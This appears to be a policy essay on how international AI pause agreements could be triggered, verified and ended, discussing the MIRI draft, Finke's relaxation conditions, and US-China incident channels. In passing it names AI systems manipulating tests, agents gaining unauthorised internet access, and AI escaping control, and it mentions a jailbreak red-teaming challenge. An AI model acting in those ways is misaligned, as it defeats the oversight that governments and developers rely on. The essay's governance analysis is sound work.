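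Scher and colleagues provide for some variety in sources of evidence, since the two great powers would have their own satellites and spies. But both would also rely on the technical body's data, so a mistake in it could mislead all three. Their rules for whistleblowers add a more independent source, because an engineer who has worked in a secret data centre can confirm that it exists even if every satellite analyst has misread the site. Engineers and officials could report violations anonymously, their employers could not lawfully punish them, and member states would offer asylum to them and their families.

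### Strategic votes and unequal stakes

Holders may also vote for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Under a three-of-five rule, if one holder always refuses because it would lose its lead in a pause, the chance of catching a real danger falls from 94% to 82%. If two always refuse, it falls to 51%.

If one holder always supports a pause in order to slow a rival, any one of the other four can complete a two-of-five trigger, and the chance of a false alarm rises from 2.3% to 18.5%. Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors would have this incentive if they had votes on a pause that applied only to the leading developers.

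Even honest holders may disregard their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that a jury that must be unanimous can convict more innocent people than one that needs only a majority. A juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, so a juror with doubts may conclude that the others have good evidence and go along with them.

Holders of a unanimous pause trigger could reason in the same way. Suppose four of the five have honestly reported a danger and the fifth has seen none. Even if only one case in a hundred is dangerous, the odds are about 139 to 1 that this danger is real, so the fifth holder should support the pause. But if all five reason like this before anyone has reported honestly, their agreement is weak evidence of danger. As a simple precaution, each holder could submit a written assessment before seeing the others'.

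States also have different amounts to lose from a pause, so they may vote differently even when they agree on the risk of disaster. Suppose a disaster would cost each of two states $1 trillion, while a pause would cost the one with a large AI industry $100 billion and the other $1 billion (all invented figures). The first should support a pause only if it thinks the risk of disaster is above 10%, but the second should support one above 0.1%.

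Equal votes would let three states with few chips stop most of the world's training while losing little themselves. The United States would probably either stay out of such an arrangement or ignore it. A pause could instead require the vote of at least one major AI power. Another option is for all members to help compensate developers for the delay, so that any state voting for a pause would pay part of the cost.

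### A temporary measure by one official

A joint trigger takes time because the holders have to examine the evidence and vote. A staged trigger avoids the initial delay by letting one official act at once. The group then decides whether the measure should last.

If waiting would create a security risk, the MIRI draft lets the Director-General, who heads its technical body, immediately change the compute limits on training, the size above which chip clusters need monitoring, or the boundaries of prohibited research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, which requires the agreement of both the United States and China. The Council can recall a Director-General who abuses this power, but this also requires both countries to agree.

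If this official raised a false alarm in 5% of years, the expected loss would be at most a day and a half of training a year, since each mistake would last no more than 30 days. That is a small loss for a trigger that works overnight. However, the draft does not specify whether the Director-General may impose the same change again when it lapses. Without a rule against this, the Director-General could keep a 30-day change in force indefinitely.

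The draft lets the Director-General raise the compute limits without a vote, as well as lower them. A Director-General who believed that the members urgently needed a stronger model for cyber defence might try to raise them. Thirty days is long enough for a very large training run, and the model would remain after the higher limit expired. Either great power could probably veto the increase, but it would be safer to let the Director-General only tighten the limits without a vote.

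By contrast, the technical body may pause a whole class of runs as well as a single one. An order against a class could stop similar projects in many countries at once, much as Alaga and Schuett want one failed test to stop related work at other companies. The order stays in force until the body lifts it or a Council member vetoes it.

### Lapse or continue

A temporary change to the limits lapses unless the Council confirms it, whereas a pause order continues unless a Council member cancels it. These rules sound like opposites, but if the United States and China both vote, they give the same result:

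| What the two powers do | A temporary change, after 30 days | A pause order |
|---|---|---|
| Both support it | Continues | Continues |
| One supports it, one objects | Lapses | Ends |
| One supports it, one does nothing | Lapses | Continues |

In both cases, one objection is enough to end the measure. If each power independently has an 80% chance of recognising a real danger, both would support continuing the measure only 64% of the time. If the support of one were enough, the measure would continue 96% of the time, but unnecessary measures would also continue about 10% of the time. These error rates depend on the number of votes required, while the default matters when a holder does nothing, perhaps because its leaders disagree or want to avoid blame.

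Under the US War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities must generally withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past the deadline by arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". A measure that is supposed to lapse without approval can therefore continue if the official who started it also interprets the rules.

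A national emergency, by contrast, continues as long as the president renews it each year, unless Congress ends it by resolution. The president can declare an emergency without a vote in Congress and can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override him. President Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has continued through decades of renewals.

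For AI, whether a measure should continue or lapse by default depends on what it stops. Pausing one suspicious training run does little harm, and wrongly letting it continue could be serious, so it makes sense for the pause to last until someone takes responsibility for cancelling it. A worldwide cut in the compute limit affects thousands of harmless projects, so the official who ordered it should have to persuade others before it becomes permanent. The MIRI draft follows this pattern, though its vetoes make both measures fragile.

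A staged trigger can also start with a warning instead of a pause, as OpenAI's internal alerts do. The response time has to match the danger. OpenAI's 30-minute response time would be far too short for two governments that must first translate the evidence.

### Graduated steps

Most warnings will be too weak to justify stopping a training run but too serious to ignore. Graduated steps let holders respond to them cheaply, then do more if the evidence gets stronger. The following example combines the five holders from the opening calculation with the time limits in the MIRI draft:

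| Step | Who may start it | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Any one holder | 36 hours to acknowledge | The developer's government must answer and preserve the records |
| Consultation | Any one holder | Five days to explain | Experts examine the evidence while inspectors watch the run |
| Partial pause | Two of five | 30 days | The suspicious run and closely related work stop |
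| Full pause | Three of five | Set by a further vote | All frontier training stops |

The chance of a false alarm falls from 22.6% for a notification to 2.3% for a partial pause and 0.12% for a full pause. Less disruptive steps can therefore be easy to trigger, while more disruptive ones require more agreement. Consultation also improves later votes, because the holders will have seen the developer's explanation.

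The two reply periods total six and a half days, in which a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than twenty times the MIRI draft's ceiling. Scher and colleagues took their procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. They cut this to five days and think even that may be too long. Holders should be able to go straight to a short partial pause if the danger could grow during the talks.

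Graduated steps may also make inaction easier. A government that doesn't want a pause can propose another round of consultation, which looks responsible and has no downside for that government. A fixed deadline for the vote on a partial pause would limit such delays, since the trigger holders would have to decide using the evidence they had.

### Safety institutes and warning signs

Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors favour having scientists rather than diplomats judge the danger in their 2025 plan for a conditional treaty. According to a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit group, a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large models and could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The treaty would have to include the United States and China, and would ideally cover military as well as civilian models.

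A network can be more accurate than a single institute. If ten independent institutes each had the error rates used above and three had to agree to a pause, the network would raise false alarms 1.2% of the time and catch 99.99% of real dangers. Both figures are better than those for two of five. But if any one of the ten could order a pause, the false alarm rate would be 40%.

The institutes would be less independent than this in practice. They share tests, hire from the same companies and answer to governments with their own interests in AI. They would also need to agree on what risk is unacceptable. The summary mentions the American nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per reactor in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on how often an advanced AI system escapes control.

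Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would have the two countries agree on warning signs in advance. Shlomit Wagman formerly led the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the body on which Trager modelled his standards agency. The signs could include:

- AI systems doing much more AI research on their own
- increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests
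- rapid progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual growth in a developer's use of computing power
- development methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing

If these signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified development work would slow or stop before the ability arrived. Wagman thinks this is more realistic than a permanent speed limit, because the two governments would only have to agree on which catastrophes to avoid. They could still disagree about censorship, surveillance and military AI.

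Because the signs measure different things, a treaty might require a consultation when one appeared and a partial pause when two did. Outsiders can detect growth in computing power through chip purchases and electricity use, but only people with access to the model can detect attempts to manipulate tests. A developer would therefore find it harder to hide all the signs than to hide one.

Several of the signs would often appear together for harmless reasons. A company that bought many more chips would probably also automate more of its research, so two signs would not always be twice the evidence. Someone would also have to judge whether safeguards were keeping up. The company, its government and a rival government are likely to disagree about that, and a list of signs can't settle it without a rule on who decides.

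### Pressure to agree

A joint trigger is useful only if both great powers accept it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It says the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling", and to give it up in exchange for a mutual slowdown.

Their diagnosis fits the problem with pauses that freeze the gap between leader and follower. Throttling could mean tighter export controls on chips, for instance. These could change China's calculation, and a government can adjust them by degrees, unlike a veto. But the United States alone would control the threat. If Washington imposed restrictions whenever it suspected a violation, false alarms would cause economic damage, and Beijing might see the safety agreement as a pretext for containing China. Linking the heaviest restrictions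 to a finding by an independent body would reduce these problems but also weaken the threat.

### Red lines and a hotline

Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September 2026, offers a more limited set of ideas. It presents separate American and Chinese views, by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

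According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that energy, finance and healthcare should have further protection. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because the two countries could otherwise use the phrase for different degrees of automation.

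These limits cover the use of AI, and none would let one country pause the other's training. They deal with a danger for which a pause would come too late. If one country's AI system attacked the other's nuclear command network, the government under attack might have only minutes to decide whether the attack was deliberate. Jiang therefore proposes a military hotline over which a government could explain that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

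A hotline works only if the other side answers. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days. The officers on duty would therefore need advance authority to share basic facts, such as whether they had ordered the operation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

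### The US-China incident channel

*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a 2024 meeting in Geneva. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed later that year that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

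In September, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. They have not said publicly which incidents would count. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, expects a notification if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

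Triolo's threshold would produce more notices, many of them about minor events. That is acceptable if each notice is only a message, and an early one could help the other country protect its own systems. Chan's threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, but the first notice might arrive after the harm. The governments could use both thresholds, with technical staff exchanging routine reports and a faster route for severe cases. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

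Each country also needs a way to learn about incidents at home. Triolo says both would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious ones. A notice must then reach the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews. The crews thought the rocket might be an American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

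The Chinese and US institutions that handle AI do not match well. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, AsiaOne reports, while responsibility in Washington is spread across several agencies. Asia Society warns that the two governments lack the bureaucratic structure to develop agreements and carry them out.

Opinions differ on how much US-China dialogue can achieve. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed an "AI red phone" and a shared definition of the security threat that would lead both countries to slow frontier development. That definition would be a first step toward a joint trigger. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers such goals too ambitious for the next phase and instead recommends regular contact between technical experts in the two governments. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi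 can do AI safety* likewise recommends starting with one or two manageable subjects, and contrasts this with Plan A's hoped-for training pause by 2029.

The cautious view fits the record so far. VOA expected the next round of talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Trump's "joint guardrails" of that month are too vague to show whether the two governments have agreed on a threshold, a deadline for replies or which staff would send the notices.

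A simple notification system can last when more demanding arrangements fail. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep giving notice of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Launch notices reveal little and help both sides avoid a disastrous mistake. Notices of many AI incidents should do the same, unless they would expose a secret military system or a weakness the other side could exploit.

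Scher and colleagues sketch how such a channel could lead to the full agreement they propose. In their hypothetical sequence, the United States and China begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then open secure communication channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs. They test verification methods and negotiate limits on training only after taking these steps.

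Advance notice of training runs would be the most useful addition to the present channel. It would give the other country time to ask questions before a run begins, whereas incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. It would also give both governments practice in counting FLOP the same way and checking each other's declarations, which they would need before either could trust a joint decision to pause.

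## Who may end a pause

States that agree on how to start a pause also need a rule for resuming training. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could lift his June order as freely as he had imposed it, so he could have corrected a mistake at any time. But if any one state could start a pause and every state had to agree to end it, a single state could start one on weak evidence and block the others from resuming indefinitely.

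The training time lost to a false alarm therefore depends on the restart rule as well as on the trigger. In the earlier example, an official's false alarms stopped training for an expected day and a half a year because each pause lapsed after 30 days. If one state could prolong each pause for a year, the expected loss would be 18 days. Governments that foresee this will ask for pauses to be harder to trigger.

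An expiry date limits the loss, but it also lets developers wait the pause out. They can buy chips, prepare data and test code on small permitted runs, then start a large run the day the pause ends. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a state has about 41% more after 90 days. A run that would have taken 29 days then takes 21, so a 90-day pause delays the finished model by only 82 days. After a two-year pause, the same run would take less than two days.

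### One pause under three rules

Suppose two states, one ahead in AI and one behind, pause frontier training, and each scores every 90-day period of the pause. The point values here are invented. Safety research is worth 10 points to each state in the first period, and its value falls by 2 points in each later period as researchers finish the easier work. Each state loses 6 points per period from delayed products. The state ahead was widening its lead before the pause, so it loses another 3 points per period, while the state behind gains 3.

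| Period | Value to the state ahead | Value to the state behind | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1–90 | +1 | +7 | +8 |
| Days 91–180 | −1 | +5 | +4 |
| Days 181–270 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Days 271–360 | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| Days 361–450 | −7 | −1 | −8 |

The state ahead wants to restart after 90 days and the state behind after 360. Their combined total is highest if they stop after 180 or 270 days, but none of the three rules produces that result unless they bargain:

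| Rule | What the state ahead does | What the state behind does | Length without a bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either may end the pause | Ends it after 90 days | Wants to continue, but prepares for an early restart | 90 days |
| Both must agree to end it | Asks to restart after 90 days and looks for something to offer | Withholds its consent | 360 days |
| It lapses after 90 days unless both renew it | Refuses to renew, and has a run ready for day 91 | Offers to renew, but has its own run ready | 90 days |

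The first and third rules give the same result here because, under both, the pause continues past day 90 only if both states want it to. But under the first rule, either state could also end the pause on day 10, perhaps because it suspected the other was about to. With a fixed term, neither state has to worry about the other ending the pause in the first 90 days.

The rule also determines which state has to offer concessions to change how long the pause lasts. If either state may end the pause, the state behind could offer trade concessions to extend it for a second period, in which it would gain 5 points and the other state would lose only 1. If both must agree to end it, the state ahead could offer chips or technology to avoid the fourth period, in which it would lose 5 points and its rival would gain only 1.

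The United States and China would each behave differently if they swapped positions. The result also depends on whether the gap was growing. If the state behind had been catching up before the pause, the 3 points would move to the other side. The state behind would want to restart after 90 days, and the state ahead could use a consent rule to keep it in second place until day 360.

### Tying the restart to evidence

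Under all three rules, training can resume whether or not AI has become safer. Finke looks for conditions that would show it has. When the parties meet a *relaxation condition*, the limit on training compute rises. Meeting a *termination condition* ends the agreement for good. Finke envisions gradual increases, though a high enough limit would effectively end the agreement.

Past treaties offer little guidance. None of the arms control and environmental treaties in Finke's survey sets criteria for ending the whole treaty once it has served its purpose. They mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave. Finke therefore proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

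- **Accuracy:** it reflects the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability:** all parties can tell without ambiguity whether they have met it.
- **Sovereignty:** it leaves each state enough control over its own policy to sign and comply.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Finke grades the main options and places expert consensus under "progress in preparedness", which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects.

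| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint international project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher.

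The best option depends on how much each test counts. Finke does not add up the grades, but suppose a high grade earns three points, a medium two and a low one. If all four tests count equally, the fixed time limit scores highest with 9 points, ahead of preparedness with 8. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, preparedness scores highest with 23 points and the time limit gets 19. Governments that are less worried about AI will probably prefer the time limit.

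### How states and companies could manipulate the conditions

*A fixed time limit.* Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can use the final years to prepare, and Finke warns that the parties might have to tighten the limits to stop them. Companies can also concentrate their lobbying on the decision date, which everyone knows in advance. Supporters of the pause can do the same, for instance by holding their most alarming test results until the month before the vote.

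*Expert consensus.* The parties could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the limits only with its approval. Governments would nominate optimists or pessimists depending on whether they wanted to restart or stay paused. The question put to the council matters as much as who sits on it. If the council must estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, its answer will depend heavily on judgement. Governments may also weigh the risks differently, and some may care more about mass unemployment than about rogue AI.

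Narrower questions are easier to answer but also easier to game. Finke suggests that the parties could require a capable model that produces no harmful output when skilled, well-rewarded attackers test it. In a 2025 experiment, attackers spent a combined 3,000 hours on one protected model, and none found a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people found such a method within five days. A company that wanted to restart would therefore ask for a short test with few attackers. An opponent of restarting would ask for a public challenge with no closing date, which somebody would probably win eventually.

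One possible condition for ending a pause is an absence of AI incidents. A database that Finke cites lists 370 incidents in 2025, more than one a day, and attributes 211 to malicious actors. The parties would have to ignore minor incidents, or they could never meet the condition. Developers could then hide serious ones or blame them on the user, and someone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause one deliberately. Finke's high grade for verifiability therefore seems generous. Even an accurate record would be weak evidence, because it would cover models below the limit, while the decision concerns models above it.

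A pause could end once the companies and governments that now compete join a single international project, where they would have less reason to neglect safety. But states eager to restart could set up a joint project in name only and leave the real work in national laboratories. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep everyone paused by staying out. The project would also need its own rule for when to build a stronger model, so this condition would postpone part of the decision about when to proceed.

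### Five years to write the conditions

Finke does not choose among the preparedness conditions, and recommends that the parties leave the choice until later. The agreement would work in this order:

1. The compute limit applies from the start, for five years.
2. During those years, the parties set up a new organisation that proposes relaxation conditions. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
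3. The parties decide whether to accept the conditions.
4. If they cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A state could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members mainly to research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke would impose the limits at once and defer only the conditions for relaxing them. In the meantime, the parties would learn how the limits affected safety research.

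Finke has the parties decide because some will worry about AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might set conditions that were too lax or too strict. But the agreement ends after five years unless the parties also agree to extend it. A state that wants to restart can therefore reject both the conditions and the extension and wait for the agreement to end, as it could under the 90-day rule in the example, though the wait is longer.

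Unanimity would make that outcome likely even if nobody were obstructive. Finke assumes that the members are the 33 governments of China and the NATO states. If each independently had a 95% chance of accepting a reasonable set of conditions, the chance that all of them would accept would be only 18%. Finke mentions letting a chosen subset of the members decide if full agreement seems too unlikely, as it does at 18%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, let a majority of its members decide what would happen after its initial 25-year term, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

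A fixed compute limit would also become less restrictive over five years as methods improved. With a threefold improvement each year, a training run at the limit would end up matching a run 243 times as large at the start. Unless the parties also restricted research or lowered the limit, it would lose much of its effect before they voted on relaxing it.

### How the MIRI halt would end

The MIRI draft has no expiry date. Its standing limit on training lasts until the technical body raises it without a veto from the United States or China, or until the Executive Council amends the agreement by consensus. Either power can therefore keep the limit in place indefinitely. The council must hold a review conference every three years and invite every member, but the other members can only recommend changes.

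The United States and China can each use a veto to prolong or end a pause on an individual run. Either can keep an oversized run halted by vetoing the technical body's approval to resume, or restart a smaller run by vetoing the body's pause order. Each could presumably also veto the body's decision to lift a pause. If China vetoed such a decision and the United States then vetoed the original pause order, it would be unclear under the draft whether the run could continue.

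Scher and colleagues suggest several developments that might justify lifting the restrictions. These include a record, over several years, of researchers solving problems in *alignment* (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The suggestions appear only in the commentary, and no article of the draft obliges the council to act on them.

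They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but that alignment may be too hard to solve in that time. They would rather prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it than prepare for a short one that leaders would have to extend.

Supporters of Plan A, which would spread development over perhaps a decade according to Axios' *First look* (2026), object that the MIRI draft has no plan for ending the halt. Defenders of the draft reply that it creates a body that can change the limits. They say this body will be able to judge the evidence once developers can make a credible case that a stronger model is safe, and that any more specific plan would be guesswork today. The critics answer that approving models one by one would amount to Plan A, except that the halt would first have slowed the safety research that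 depends on stronger models.

The defenders are right that nobody can write the final test yet, and Finke defers it for a similar reason. But the defenders' reply does not address the vetoes. Even if the technical body found a model safe, the United States or China could refuse to raise the limit because the halt served its interests. The council could reduce this problem by voting at each three-year review on a published recommendation from the technical body and requiring any state that rejects it to explain why. States would keep their vetoes but would find it harder to present self-interest as caution.

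Plan A has a similar gap. The critique *AI 2040* points out that the plan explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's chips, but has no procedure for deciding what either may build. In an episode set in 2031, American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese method that would let AI systems keep learning after release. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until both agree to a ban. One of the plan's writers replied that they would welcome a better procedure, and that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation.

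### If the pause ends badly

A halt may also end without anyone deciding that AI has become safe. One commenter on Raemon's LessWrong post *Shut it down vs controlled takeoff* says this could happen because of elections, the deaths of leaders, shifts in power between countries or better ways to hide data centres. Development might then rush ahead, with as much risk as if the halt had never happened. One of Plan A's writers estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that an international slowdown would collapse or become badly impaired within five years, and therefore wants researchers to use stronger models for safety work while the deal lasts.

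*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that a failed pause can leave the world worse off, because it uses up political support and the leader's head start while chips accumulate. Its writer still thinks that even a simple slowdown is probably better than none.

Plan A would let a great many chips accumulate. Forethought calculates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster if the limits failed. Self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have years of published but prohibited methods ready to use.

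The MIRI draft's research restrictions and production cap would reduce this danger. Forethought instead leans towards having states stop adding computing power and let software improve slowly, though it acknowledges that larger models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller, more opaque ones.

Whichever approach states choose, raising the limit in steps is safer than removing it all at once. If the MIRI ceiling rose from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP in tenfold steps, for example, inspectors could test models trained with up to 10^25 FLOP before anyone trained larger ones. The parties should agree in advance that the limit stays where it is if a model fails its tests, because a state with a large training run ready would otherwise press for the next increase.
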